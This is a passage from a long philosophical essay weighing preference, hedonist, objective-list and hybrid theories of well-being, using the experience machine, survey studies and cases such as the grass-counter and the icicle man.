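Lasagna is a poor test, though, because people mostly want it for the pleasure of eating it, and Tully stipulates that he would feel none. A better test is a depressed father who has stopped responding to news of his daughter. Many people would say that he still wants her to be safe, and that it would be bad for him if she were killed, even if he couldn't feel it at the time. Dormant desires therefore seem to matter in some cases. Tully's argument is stronger when he limits it to people whose brain damage has removed the basis of their desires, because they have no dormant desires left.

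It is uncertain how many severely depressed people want nothing. In *Depression and the Good* (Blog of the APA, 2023), a writer who has been too depressed to get out of bed is baffled by the claim that such people have no desires. Someone who is unable to act may still want things. Yu (2025), in *Well‑Being, Depression, and Desire*, argues that the problem arises only for people whose depression has left them with no feelings, and offers desire theorists a reply even in that case. A more common case may be harder for them. *Desire Satisfaction Theories and the Problem of Depression* (2020) points out that people with clinical depression tend to want very little and to get most of it, so a desire theory seems to imply that they are doing fairly well.

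A desire theorist can explain why most of these people would be better off without depression, by comparing their lives with the ones they would otherwise have. If a prisoner would recover after being freed, freedom would give him years of satisfied desires. The comparison doesn't explain why his present state is so bad in itself, since someone in a dreamless sleep also has a total of zero. The theorist could add that pain or apathy is bad for people whatever they want. Tully thinks it strange to explain goods by desires and bads by something else, but the resonance requirement concerns only goods, so it doesn't rule this out.

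### How strong a requirement survives

Ann's case and the missing-attitude cases together support a fairly weak requirement. For a thing to be good in itself for a person, it seems they must respond favourably to something about it while they have it, in a way that a newborn could. They don't need to have wanted it beforehand, to value it, or to have a preference about it in particular. Informed approval alone is not enough, so gardening does the monk no good in itself on a day when he is indifferent to everything about it.

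It is less clear that the response has to involve feeling, as Fanciullo believes. In *On the Objectivity of Welfare*, Sarch (2009) holds that a life with no pleasure or pain could still contain some well-being if it was particularly successful. A scientist who feels nothing might still care about solving a problem, see the point of it, and solve it. The man with the radios sees nothing good in what he does, but she does, so it seems reasonable to count her kind of wanting as engagement. Sarch goes further. He finds all five of Rosati's arguments for a resonance requirement unsound and concludes that well-being is partly independent of people's responses.

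Even if the weak requirement is true, it doesn't establish that preference is a constituent of well-being. The preference theorist also needs premise 4, which moves from what a benefit requires to what makes it a benefit. That inference doesn't always hold. Nobody can enjoy a concert unless they are awake, but being awake is not part of what makes the concert good for them. A preference theorist might say that so many different goods all require a favourable response, and that the best explanation is that the response helps to make them good. This has some force in the scientist's case, where there is no pleasure to offer as an explanation. In the case of the baby in the bath, a hedonist can say that the pleasure explains everything and that liking the bath is just part of enjoying it.

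## What hedonists and objective-list theorists reply

Hedonists can easily explain the case of the baby in the bath, because the obvious good in it is pleasure. Their hardest case is a person who has all the pleasure they could ask for but hardly anything else they want. Robert Nozick described such a case in 1974, and it has led many philosophers to reject hedonism.

### The experience machine

Nozick imagines a machine that stimulates a person's brain to give them any experiences they like. In the 1989 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reproduces, a user can seem to write a great poem or to love someone who loves them back. The user must decide whether to plug in for life. Once inside, they will forget having done so, and everyone else can have a machine too, so nobody outside needs their help. Most people say they would refuse.

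Hedonism seems to imply that people who refuse to plug into the experience machine are making a mistake, since life on the machine would be more pleasant. A preference theorist can explain why refusing isn't a mistake. Suppose a woman wants to write a great novel. On the machine she believes she is writing one, but there is no novel. She wanted to write it, not just to have the experience of writing it, so her preference is unsatisfied even if she feels satisfied.

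This explanation implies that the machine may well be best for people who would like to plug in. Anyone who thinks a life of illusion is poor for everybody will object. According to Bramble's *Experience Machine* (2016), Nozick himself thought that the case refuted desire theories as well as hedonism, and that well-being includes some kind of connection with reality. That conclusion fits an objective-list theory. A preference theorist can answer that we misjudge the willing user because we imagine ourselves in the tank, still wanting to be out of it.

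Hedonists have tried to explain away people's refusals to enter the experience machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that they start from the paradox of hedonism, which is that people get more pleasure when they don't aim at it. Someone who plays chess only for enjoyment will find it hard to get absorbed in the game, and will enjoy it more if she cares about winning. So even if pleasure were the only good, people would do well to value achievement and truth for their own sakes, and people who did so would recoil from the machine.

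This is a reasonable account of how the conviction might arise, though a critic could give a similar account of our attachment to pleasure, which was also useful to our ancestors. A preference theorist can add that a preference is still a preference whatever caused it. If the woman prefers writing a novel to seeming to write one, the difference affects her well-being on the actual-preference theory. But this only shows that the theory is consistent. The argument against hedonism relied on our judgement that the real novelist is better off, and the hedonist has offered another explanation of that judgement.

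### Surveys about the machine

Other critics blame more specific biases. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, points to risk aversion and status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. Several researchers have changed the story to see whether people's answers change. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, describes earlier experiments by De Brigard and Dan Weijers and adds a new one. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick’s experience machine*, compare the machine with a pill.

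| Experiment | The choice | Share choosing the machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 79 people | Plug in yourself, as in Nozick's 1974 story | 16% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Plug in yourself, in a shorter version | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Take a pill that gives pleasant experiences | 53% |
| De Brigard | You are already on a machine, and your real life is in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
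| De Brigard | The same, but in real life you are a millionaire in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers, 82 people | Advise a stranger whose machine life would be much more pleasant | 54.5% |
| Rowland, 81 people | Advise a stranger whose two lives would be equally pleasant | 10% |

The prison figure is weaker evidence of status quo bias than it looks, because few people would choose prison over anything pleasant. The Monaco result is better evidence, since half the participants would stay on a machine that most people refuse to enter. But not every attachment to the status quo is a bias. Weijers (2018), in *Experience machine experiments*, mentions Basil Smith's suggestion that people want to keep their existing relationships, which may be rational. A preference theorist should agree, because a woman who wants to stay with her husband doesn't want an equally charming replacement.

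Weijers tried to remove the bias with a story about Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life on a machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. Participants had to ignore the effects on other people and say "what is the best thing for Boris to do for himself". A small majority recommended the machine. Rowland objects that they may have thought reality was good for Boris but much less important than pleasure. When Rowland made the two lives equally pleasant, 73 of 81 people recommended reality. Seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

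The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises Rowland for not letting people answer that the lives were equally good. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 said in their explanation that it made no difference, and that people who were indifferent should have split about evenly. Another difficulty is that even someone who is nearly sure that hedonism is true should choose reality when they would lose no pleasure by doing so, in case hedonism is false. Rowland's result therefore suggests that most people give reality some weight, but doesn't show that they give it much.

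Many participants also ignore the thought experiment's stipulations. In Weijers's study, 34 per cent of those who refused Nozick's machine rejected some part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down. Löhr, in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found that failures of imagination affected 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 per cent of the laypeople. Together, the surveys show that Nozick's original story exaggerates how strongly people prefer reality to pleasure, but they do not support hedonism, which implies that reality should count for nothing in itself.

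### Judging other people's lives

In *The Folk Theory of Well-Being* (2024), Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues tested all three main theories without using experience machines, by asking people directly how well someone's life was going. Each of 1,253 people recruited online read one story about Richard, a painter, investor or footballer, and rated from 1 to 7 how well his life went for him. The average rating fell from 6.7 to 3.9 when Richard was sad instead of very happy, from 6.7 to 5.4 when he was a failure instead of a great success, and only from 6.5 to 5.6 when he had never wanted his career instead of always wanting it.

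A second study, with 1,128 people, set happiness against the other two. In one story, Jenny happily teaches ballet in a small town but has always wanted to be a famous ballerina in Paris. In another, she is the famous ballerina and would still choose that life over any other, but she is miserable. Ratings averaged 5.6 for the versions of this story in which the person was happy without getting what they wanted, and 3.7 for those in which they got it but were unhappy.

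Bronsteen and colleagues conclude that ordinary people count happiness, preferences and success, but happiness most. They admit that they can't be sure the happy Jenny, the teacher, is as happy as the famous Jenny is satisfied. A preference theorist can add that the famous Jenny has her greatest wish but presumably also wants not to feel bad from morning to night, and that wish is frustrated every day. The teacher gets many smaller things she wants, so a summative theory could rank her higher. The result is more awkward for the global theory, because the famous Jenny has the life she would choose over any other. Plant (2025), in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, argues that the global theory is indistinguishable from the view that well-being is satisfaction with one's life, and finds it implausible.

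Kneer and Haybron told people about a cheerful man who doesn't know that his family and friends despise him. Their ratings all depended most on his state of mind, but the deception affected their judgements of whether he had a good life more than their judgements of whether he was happy. Philosophers are further from hedonism. In a survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers that Bronsteen and colleagues cite, 13 per cent accepted hedonism, 19 per cent a desire theory and 53 per cent an objective list. Philosophers may have thought harder about the question, or they may have learned from textbooks that Nozick's machine refutes hedonism.

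### Choosing something other than happiness

If people always preferred what they expected to make them happiest, it would be hard to tell a preference theory from hedonism outside thought experiments. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) tested whether people do prefer this way. They studied 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 Cornell University students. One of the thirteen scenarios offers a choice between a job that pays $80,000 a year and allows seven and a half hours of sleep, and a job that pays $140,000 but has unusual hours that allow about six. For each pair of options, most participants said which they thought they would choose and which they thought would make them happier. One wording of the second question was "which do you think would give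 you a happier life as a whole?"

The option people expected to make them happier was the one they chose 83 per cent of the time. The disagreements usually went in the same direction. Among the students, 23 per cent thought the job with more sleep would make them happier but chose the better-paid one, and only 1 per cent did the reverse. Similarly, 35 per cent expected to be happier following their interests but chose a practical career path, against 3 per cent the other way. (These figures leave out students who expected no difference.) Only 5 per cent gave conflicting answers when choosing between an apple and an orange, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the disagreements. After expected happiness, the factors that best explained the choices were a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status.

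The study's participants made imaginary choices, and people may choose differently when real money is at stake. But the study does separate preference from expected happiness, because most participants made both judgements with the same information. A hedonist can reply that those who chose the money were willing to sacrifice some well-being, perhaps for their families, or were unwise. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* raises the possibility that such choices aren't mistakes. The data can't determine which explanation is correct, but they do show that preference theorists aren't just hedonists who measure happiness indirectly.

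### Ng's argument from informed preference

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* (1999) that Harsanyi's reasons for replacing actual preferences with informed ones are also reasons for replacing informed preferences with happiness.

The first concerns preferences about other people. Suppose a father gives up an evening out so that his daughter can go to a party, which gives her 10 units of happiness. He wants her to be happy but gets no pleasure from it. If we count both her happiness and the satisfaction of his preference for it when adding up everyone's well-being, we count the same 10 units more than once. Ng would count any pleasure he took in her happiness, but not his concern for it alone.

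Ng's second argument is that even informed people have irrational tendencies. They care too little about their future welfare, and evolution has disposed them to pursue biological fitness at the expense of their welfare. Harsanyi already discounts preferences that come from ignorance or compulsion, so Ng thinks he should also discount preferences that come from these tendencies. Ng allows that, in practice, governments may often do best to follow people's preferences.

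A preference theorist can accept the first argument and exclude the father's concern for his daughter from the calculation. That doesn't affect the woman who wants to write a real novel, since her preference is about her own life. On the second argument, Sidgwick and Rawls had already corrected for neglect of the future without appealing to happiness. The preference for fitness is different, because if a couple want children while knowing that they would be happier without them, Ng can call this irrational only by assuming that happiness is what they should want for themselves. So the last step from informed preference to happiness needs hedonism as a premise.

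### Pleasure as a kind of wanting

Eating a hamburger, reading Shakespeare and playing water polo can all be pleasant, yet they don't seem to share a single feeling. Some philosophers therefore hold an attitude theory of pleasure, on which an experience is pleasant because the person has a favourable attitude to it. In a simple version, a pleasure is an experience that the person wants to continue.

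If this is right, preference is part of pleasure, and a hedonist can hardly deny that preference contributes to well-being. Hedonism would then be close to a preference theory that counts only what people want their own experience to be like. Hedonists and preference theorists would still disagree about the woman who wants to write a novel, because she wants something beyond her experience.

A hedonist who wants to keep preference out altogether can reject the attitude theory. Red and blue look different, but both are colours, and pleasures may likewise all be pleasant without feeling alike in any other way. Wanting an experience to continue also doesn't seem to be enough to make it pleasant, since a man may want to go on looking at pictures of a disaster without enjoying them. An attitude theorist can reply that he wants to know what happened, not to have the experience for its own sake,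 but it is then less obvious which wants constitute pleasure. Declan Smithies reverses the explanation and argues that desires matter to well-being because they consist in pleasure and displeasure.

Pallies (2025), in *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, develops a related view without claiming that desire consists in pleasure. On this view, our attitudes make a thing good for us if and only if we are disposed to take pleasure in it, that is, to have pleasant experiences that represent it. This differs from hedonism because the thing itself is good for us, not just the pleasure. Someone on the experience machine takes pleasure in a novel that doesn't exist, so they miss a good that a real novelist has.

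Pallies supports the view with two violinists who play at a party. Newbie expects people to ignore her and would be thrilled if they listened. Diva takes their attention for granted and would hate to be ignored. Both are too absorbed in the music to notice what the guests do. Both prefer an attentive audience, and the preference may be equally strong, but attention seems very good for Newbie, while neglect seems very bad for Diva. Suppose the gap between the two outcomes is 10 units for each:

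| | Guests listen | Guests ignore her |
|---|---|---|
| Newbie | +10 | 0 |
| Diva | 0 | −10 |

A comparative preference determines only the difference in well-being between two options, not how far either is above or below zero. A preference theorist could reply that this difference is enough to say that each woman is better off with attention than with neglect. But to say how well either woman is doing, the theorist must appeal to a further attitude, such as attraction or aversion, which Pallies thinks is a matter of pleasure and displeasure.

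To show that approval without pleasure isn't enough, Pallies describes Eva, who walks to work through a park because her parents told her it was better than walking through the city. She values the walks and believes they are good for her, but takes no pleasure in them before, during or afterwards. If she gradually stopped valuing them, it seems she would lose nothing. The example is persuasive partly because Eva got her opinion from her parents and never examined it. The scientist who feels nothing, yet cares about a problem and solves it, is a harder case for Pallies because her interest in the problem is her own.

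### The grass-counter

Objective-list theorists agree that reality matters, but deny that it matters because people want it. *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being* (Rice 2013) lists loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement and pleasure, and appeals to people's considered judgements for support. In one case that prompts such judgements, Shelly Kagan's deceived businessman thinks his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, but they are all pretending for their own gain. A life that felt the same but included real love and respect seems better. A preference theorist can agree, since the businessman surely wants the love and respect to be real. To separate the two theories, we need a case of someone who doesn't want the things on the list.

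The usual example is Rawls's grass-counter. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, she is a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all about the lives open to her and develops an overriding desire to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. She makes no factual mistake, so the informed-preference theory implies that this life is best for her. A list theorist will say that she is missing friendship, knowledge and achievement, and that a theory that leaves out this loss must be wrong.

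Rawls accepted that counting grass would be good for such a person, and some preference theorists do too. They can point out that we suspect a neurosis, and that we also regret the theorems she will never prove, which is a loss to mathematics but not necessarily to her. It is also hard to believe that she would be better off if friends persuaded her to go back to mathematics and she spent forty years proving theorems she didn't care about. But most people would be sorry, for their child's sake, if their own child grew up to count grass, even contentedly. This feeling counts against a pure preference theory, though it doesn't show that the child's preferences don't matter at all. Hedonists have trouble with the case as well, since in Rawls's original version counting grass is the man's only pleasure.

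### Do we want things because they are good?

List theorists have a more general objection, which the encyclopedia traces to Aristotle's remark that "desire is consequent on opinion rather than opinion on desire". A woman wants to write a great novel because she thinks it would be a good thing to do, and her reason for thinking so isn't that it would satisfy her desire. A preference theorist seems to get the explanation backwards by saying that the novel is good for her because she wants to write it.

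The objection is persuasive about ambitions like hers. If she came to think that novels were worthless, she would probably stop wanting to write one, and she would not regard the change as a mere shift in taste. The objection is less persuasive about an adult's desire for coffee or a newborn's desire for milk. People often have such desires without first judging their objects good, and getting what they want still seems to benefit them.

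Even in the novelist's case, a preference theorist can distinguish what she thinks is worthwhile from what is good for her. She may think that writing a great novel or composing a great symphony would be a fine thing for anyone to do, but her high opinion of symphonies doesn't make composing one good for *her*. On this view, writing the novel would benefit her more because she wants to write it. Her opinion about what is worthwhile can explain her desire, and her desire explains why writing the novel is good for her. A list theorist can reply that achievement is good for everyone, and that she is more likely to achieve something in fiction because people work harder at what they care about. That reply makes her desire only a cause of the benefit, and it is most plausible when her talents match her wishes. If she could do equally well at either, most people would still think the novel was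 better for her.

### The charge of elitism

Critics often call objective-list theories elitist because these theories imply that some things are good for people who neither enjoy nor want them. The charge is strongest when the list reflects the tastes of the educated, and weaker when it consists of goods like friendship and health.

List theorists can answer that a theory might be both elitist and true. They can also put autonomy on the list, so that running one's own life is itself a good. As with adaptive preferences, one can think that a man would be better off reading history and still deny that anyone may make him do it. According to the encyclopedia, John Stuart Mill's position was close to this on some interpretations.

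These replies address the political worry, but a preference theorist can still ask how the history would be good for a man whom it bores. A list theorist who accepts a resonance requirement can say that knowledge benefits him only once he takes some interest in it, but this means giving up a purely objective list. Preference theorists, however, have only a weak basis for the charge of elitism, because the informed-preference theory also implies that the man is wrong about his own good if he would prefer history after learning what it was like.

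## Preference as one part of well-being

List theorists can make preference part of well-being in different ways. One might say that history benefits a person only once he takes an interest in it, which makes his interest part of the benefit. Another might keep history on the list without that condition and add getting what one wants as a separate item.

### Two meanings of "partial constituent"

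On the pluralist reading, a satisfied preference is one good among several. A woman's life might go better because she gets the job she wanted, or because she learns some history. The job benefits her because she wanted it, but learning history benefits her even if she didn't want to. On the hybrid reading, a preference is one component of every benefit. Something is good for her only if she wants it and it is worth having, so learning history doesn't benefit her unless she wants to learn it.

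Pluralists and hybrid theorists both count preference as part of well-being, but they disagree about how it contributes. For the pluralist, each part of well-being contributes independently, as rent and wages each add to a landlord's income. For the hybrid theorist, preference is more like the width of a field, since width and length produce area only together.

Woodard, in *Hybrid Theories*, distinguishes constituents of well-being from factors, which help to explain why a constituent is good for someone. Pluralists believe in several kinds of constituent, while hybrid theorists believe in several factors and may recognise only one kind of constituent, such as success in a worthwhile pursuit that the person wants. On a hybrid theory, a preference is a component of every constituent but not a constituent by itself. So the claim that a person's preference must be part of what makes anything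 good for them has to be read in the hybrid sense. A pluralist rejects that claim, even if they count many satisfied preferences as benefits.

### Hybrids that require both

The best-known hybrid comes at the end of *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984). Hedonists ask whether knowledge or the awareness of beauty would be good for someone who neither enjoyed it nor wanted it to continue. They answer no, and conclude that all the value lies in the enjoyment or the desire. Parfit replies that they assume a whole is worth only the sum of its parts. He suggests, without committing himself, that what is good for someone may be to have things like knowledge and mutual love while strongly wanting them, and that having them or wanting them may have little or no value without the other. In that case, the hedonist and the list theorist each "put forward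 as sufficient something that was only necessary".

Joseph Raz holds that well-being consists mainly in succeeding, through one's own efforts, in worthwhile goals, which include relationships and commitments as well as projects. Hooker (2015), in *The Elements of Well-Being*, quotes Raz's claim that "a person's belief that his goal is valuable does not make it so". Raz explains this without simply overruling the person. Someone who goes to art school because she thinks it worthwhile usually wants not to go if it isn't, so success in a worthless goal wouldn't give her what she wanted.

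That explanation works for most ambitions, but not for one described by the philosopher Richard Kraut. A man wants to knock down as many icicles as he can before they melt, and he spends his winters doing so, with a hired crew and a fleet of trucks to reach the high ones. He needn't think that the icicles deserve to be knocked down. To sharpen the case, Woodard adds that the man gets no pleasure from it. Kraut thinks that satisfying this desire does the man no good. More information wouldn't obviously change the result, since he seems to have made no factual mistake. This is one reason some philosophers prefer a hybrid theory to the informed-preference theory.

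Robert Adams holds that well-being is the enjoyment of the excellent. In his example, a woman swimming the English Channel may be cold, tired and anxious in the water, but she has enjoyed something excellent if she savours the achievement afterwards. Susan Wolf applies a similar structure to meaning, which she regards as one element of a good life. She says meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". Hurka (2019), in *On ‘Hybrid’ Theories of Personal Good*, classes her theory as moderate because it gives attraction and worth some value separately and more when combined, whereas a radical hybrid gives them value only when combined.

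Not all of these theories clearly support treating preference as part of well-being. Parfit requires wanting, and goals, as Raz understands them, involve something like long-term desires. But Adams requires enjoyment, so his theory makes preference a component of well-being only if enjoying something partly consists in favouring it. What Wolf calls engagement is a mixture of attitudes, and her claim covers only the meaningful part of a good life.

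Steven Wall and David Sobel defend a more permissive theory. They think a person can benefit from getting something she prefers even if it has no worth, and from getting something worthwhile even if she doesn't care for it. A person choosing between two ice creams is better off with the flavour she likes more, though neither deserves to be liked more. If preferences counted only when their objects merited them, Wall and Sobel argue, the theory would have no truly subjective part, since a person's attitudes would only reflect a value that was already there. They still allow objective values to limit which preferences count.

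For single benefits, this is much closer to the pluralist meaning than to Parfit's. But Wall and Sobel again require both kinds of value for a life as a whole to be good. Enough misery can spoil a life of great achievement, and a pleasant life can fail to be good if it is debased and pointless throughout. Wall and Sobel (2025) also describe single goods whose value has two sources, and friendship may be one of them. Part of a friendship's value to a woman could come from what makes any friendship valuable, and part from a fondness for this particular friend that nothing about him requires her to feel.

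### Three rules for combining worth and preference

A theorist who gives weight to both preference and worth has to say how they combine. Let $p$ be the strength of a person's preference for something they have, and $w$ its worth, with neither below zero. Three simple rules for the benefit $B$ are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Adding:}\quad & B = p + w\\
\text{Multiplying:}\quad & B = p \times w\\
\text{Conditional worth:}\quad & B = p + w \ \text{ if } p > 0,\ \text{ and } 0 \text{ if } p = 0
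\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose three people get no pleasure, so that pleasure doesn't affect the comparison between them. The first is an amateur astronomer who has always wanted to understand the stars and now does. The second is the orphan monk, who has learned the same astronomy because his abbot made him and doesn't care about it. The third is Kraut's icicle man. The numbers in this example are invented.

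| Pursuit | $p$ | $w$ | Adding | Multiplying | Conditional worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy, for the amateur who loves it | 4 | 6 | 10 | 24 | 10 |
| Astronomy, for the monk who doesn't want it | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Icicles, for the man who loves knocking them down | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Only the order within each column and the placement of the zeros matter, because the three rules use different scales. The 24 therefore doesn't show that the amateur is better off under multiplying than under the other rules. All three rules put the amateur first. Adding also gives the other two some well-being, which is the pluralist verdict, while multiplying gives them none, as a radical hybrid requires. Under conditional worth, the icicle man benefits but the monk does not.

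Conditional worth therefore fits neither meaning exactly. Like a hybrid, it makes preference a component of every benefit, but it also allows a preference for something worthless to be enough for a small benefit. It is a preference theory on which the benefit is greater when the thing preferred is worthwhile.

The rule also has an awkward jump. If the monk's interest in astronomy rose from nothing to 0.1, his benefit would leap from 0 to 6.1, and it is hard to believe that a flicker of interest could do so much. A theorist can avoid this by letting worth magnify the benefit of a preference:

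$$B = p\left(1 + \frac{w}{4}\right).$$

This gives the same 10, 0 and 4 for the three people, but only 0.25 for the monk's flicker. Woodard also describes a view on which enjoyment and goodness each count for something alone, and for more as the other increases. With preference in place of enjoyment, a simple version is $B = p + w + pw/4$, which gives 16, 6 and 4. Woodard counts this as a hybrid too, because what each factor contributes depends on the other. This sense of "hybrid" is looser than the one defined above, since the monk now benefits without a preference.

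Adding and multiplying can rank two options differently even when a person wants both and both have some worth. Heathwood imagines rewarding a friend who would be ecstatic at a Madonna concert but would only mildly enjoy Miles Davis, on a theory on which Davis's music is much worthier. Suppose Davis has a worth of 8 and the friend's preference for him has a strength of 3, while Madonna has a worth of 2 and the preference for her has a strength of 10.

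| | Adding | Multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| Miles Davis | 11 | 24 |
| Madonna | 12 | 20 |

Multiplying favors Davis, which seems a poor way to thank the friend. Adding narrowly favors Madonna, but if the friend's preference for Madonna had a strength of 8, adding would favor Davis too, by 11 to 10. As Woodard says, a hybrid theorist can avoid this result by giving the friend's attitude priority over the quality of the music. Counting her preferences double, for instance, would put Madonna back ahead, 18 to 14. But the more weight the theorist gives her preferences, the less the hybrid differs from an ordinary preference theory.

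Multiplying worth by strength of preference has a separate problem with bad things. Suppose a man's friend betrays him, which has a worth of −6, and he minds it with a strength of −4. The product is +24, which makes the betrayal a large benefit, yet nobody thinks the man is better off overall. Hurka thinks a fitting negative attitude, such as shame at one's own malice, could have some value, but that the evil may outweigh it. A theorist who multiplies needs a different rule for harms, and has to explain why worth and preference should combine differently for goods and bads.

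Adding avoids that trouble but makes the two kinds of good fully interchangeable. Enough trivial satisfactions could then make up for the lack of everything worthwhile. Hurka suggests that a pluralist can reduce this problem by making each good count for relatively more when a life has less of it. Suppose a life's total is $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$, where $a$ and $b$ are the amounts of two goods. A life with 100 units of one and none of the other scores 10, while a life with 50 of each scores about 14. Hurka concedes that a vast enough amount of one good could still outscore any mixture, but for most people the best life available will contain both.

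### Faults from both parents

A radical hybrid counts something as a benefit only if a preference theory and a list theory would both count it. It therefore avoids cases in which only one of them counts too much. The list requirement excludes the icicles, and the preference requirement excludes the unwanted astronomy. But where either theory counts too little, the hybrid does too. If a preference theory cannot count anything as a benefit to people who have lost their desires, neither can a hybrid that requires desire. Pluralism counts whatever either theory would count, so it avoids omissions that only one theory makes but inherits the excesses of both, including the icicles. Neither structure automatically combines the strengths of both theories, so each needs support from particular cases.

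The most common objection to radical hybrids is that they give no value to harmless, trivial pleasures. Hooker describes Ajay, who has some success in worthwhile goals. Someone then introduces him to a drink he can savour every night before bed. The drink contributes nothing to his goals but seems to make his life go slightly better. If the drink has no worth, any theory that multiplies by worth implies that it does not improve his life.

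Raz anticipated the objection. He says that enjoying the sun on a beach or seeing a pretty rose does not make his life better unless the pleasure fits in with his activities, as the rose would for a flower lover. Hooker agrees that the rose matters more to a flower lover but thinks that it still does someone who isn't one a little good. Hooker seems to be right, because Raz himself allows that such pleasures are "valuable as pleasures", and it is hard to see whom they could be valuable for if not the person who has them.

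Other defenders say that these pleasures do have worthwhile objects. Adams holds that physical pleasure is normally the enjoyment of healthy life, which is an excellence. Shelly Kagan suggests that every sensory pleasure might be an enjoyment of the goodness of one's own body. This could cover Ajay's drink, but it is harder to apply to someone who enjoys counting grains of sand, as Woodard points out, or to the pleasant dreams that Hooker offers as an alternative to the drink. The reply also makes the requirement of worth much less demanding, because if enjoying a drink counts as enjoying one's healthy body, enjoying the exercise of knocking down icicles might count too.

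A hybrid theorist can also deny that Ajay is better off. Woodard defends this kind of answer by arguing that we shouldn't hold hybrid theories to a stricter standard than hedonism. Many people think that achievements benefit a person even without enjoyment, and we don't usually treat that as a decisive objection to hedonism. This is a fair point, but many philosophers doubt the benefit that the hedonist denies, while hardly anyone doubts that a nightly pleasure with no bad effects is good for Ajay.

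Hurka proposes the simpler repair of counting pleasure as a separate good alongside the compound. This accounts for Ajay's case, but it gives up the claim that every benefit has a worthwhile object. It may also give up the claim that every benefit includes a preference, depending on what pleasure is. If enjoying the drink partly consists in wanting the taste to continue, Ajay does have a preference, and his case refutes only the requirement that the object be worthwhile.

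### Worthwhile things that nobody wanted

The converse objection is that worthwhile things can benefit people who don't want them. Hooker imagines a woman who resents a relationship for years and then comes to see it as a blessing. It may have been the only significant good in her life. She might think she had been better off all along than she realised, and Hooker holds that this could have been true even if she had never come to think so.

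However, her later gratitude makes the case more persuasive than it should be. It suggests that she already liked something about the relationship, such as the comfort or good company, and resented something else about it, perhaps her dependence. If so, she had a favourable response from the start. If she had liked nothing about the relationship and resented it until she died, it would be much less clear that it was good for her. Her case would then resemble that of Ann, who finds nothing attractive in her job or her family.

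Hurka gives a better example, in which Tiger Woods plays golf only for the money and would happily count blades of grass if that paid more. His life is full of other pleasures, including the sunshine on the fairways, but he has no interest in golf for its own sake. Radical hybrids imply that he is no better off than if he had earned the same money by counting grass. Hurka finds this hard to accept because the golf is so excellent.

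A hybrid theorist can answer that the excellence makes Woods's life more impressive but not better for Woods. Kagan similarly distinguishes how well someone's life is going from how well off the person is. Hurka doubts that "good for" adds anything to "good", so the example is more likely to persuade people who share that doubt. Others can test it by imagining that they are advising Woods purely for his own sake, and that he could switch to the grass with no loss of money or pleasure. It isn't obvious that they should care which he chose.

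### Whether the preference itself matters

Hurka also argues that most hybrid theories don't combine a subjective part with an objective one. Suppose a man reads a poem he doesn't enjoy while eating a piece of chocolate he does. He has a worthwhile activity and a pleasure at the same time, but the pleasure doesn't make the reading better for him because it isn't pleasure in the poem. An attitude about what he is doing isn't enough either, since on a radical hybrid theory, loving icicles doesn't add to well-being. The attitude has to fit its object, and whether it fits doesn't depend on what the man thinks or wants. So the preference seems to count because it is the right response to something good, which makes it a kind of virtue.

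If that is correct, adding the values of the separate goods may explain everything that seemed to need a compound. Hurka points to Aristotle, who presumably took pleasure in what he believed was knowledge of the laws of motion. His beliefs were largely false, so he lacked the knowledge, but he had the fitting attitude to it, which Hurka thinks was good in itself. Someone who knows the laws and doesn't care has the knowledge without the attitude. A physicist who knows them and loves knowing them has both goods and is better off than either. This ranking doesn't show whether the combination adds a further value. If the attitude is worth 4 and the knowledge 6, the physicist is best off whether the total is 10 or 16, and our intuitions are not precise enough to tell which it is.

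This is a strong argument against moderate hybrids, on which the parts have value alone and more together. It is weaker against radical hybrids, which we can test by removing a part. If learning astronomy does the monk no good, the value of the amateur's astronomy can't be a sum in which the knowledge counts for 6 by itself. Hurka's argument therefore depends on his view that unwanted knowledge is good for people, which the radical hybrid theorist denies.

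His point about fit still matters to a preference theorist. Someone who values the amateur's love of astronomy only as a proper response to the stars has not shown that people benefit from getting what they prefer. Showing that requires a case where the preference makes a difference that the worth of its object doesn't settle. The novelist who could compose a symphony equally well is such a case, because admiring either work would be fitting, but the novel she prefers to write still seems better for her.

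### Which arguments support which meaning

The novelist's case shows that preference affects how much something benefits a person, but it can't show which meaning is right. Both of her options are worthwhile, and adding, multiplying and conditional worth all imply that she benefits more from the one she wants more. The concert case distinguishes adding from multiplying, but a hybrid theorist can avoid that result by giving more weight to the friend's attitude. Cases where either preference or worth is missing test the two meanings more directly, because the meanings differ over whether something can benefit a person in those cases.

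Arguments that start from the absence of one good tend to support pluralism. Sarch allows some well-being in a successful life without pleasure and some in a pleasant life without worthwhile success. He therefore rejects theories that adjust either enjoyment or satisfied desires for worth, and proposes one with happiness and success as separate components. Lin (2014), in *Pluralism About Well-Being*, argues from timing. Whenever someone feels a pleasure, something good for them is present at exactly the times when they feel it, so some good must exist only at those times. If something else can be good for them when they feel no pleasure, there must be at least two goods. Neither argument shows that one of the goods is a satisfied preference, since Sarch's second component is success and Lin's second good could be knowledge.

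Of these arguments, only the resonance requirement supports making preference necessary, and it supports less than Parfit's theory needs. The weak form that survived the missing-attitude cases requires some favourable response, which might be a liking rather than a preference. It also does not support requiring worth, the case for which rests on people like the icicle man and the grass-counter. A radical hybrid therefore needs two independent arguments.

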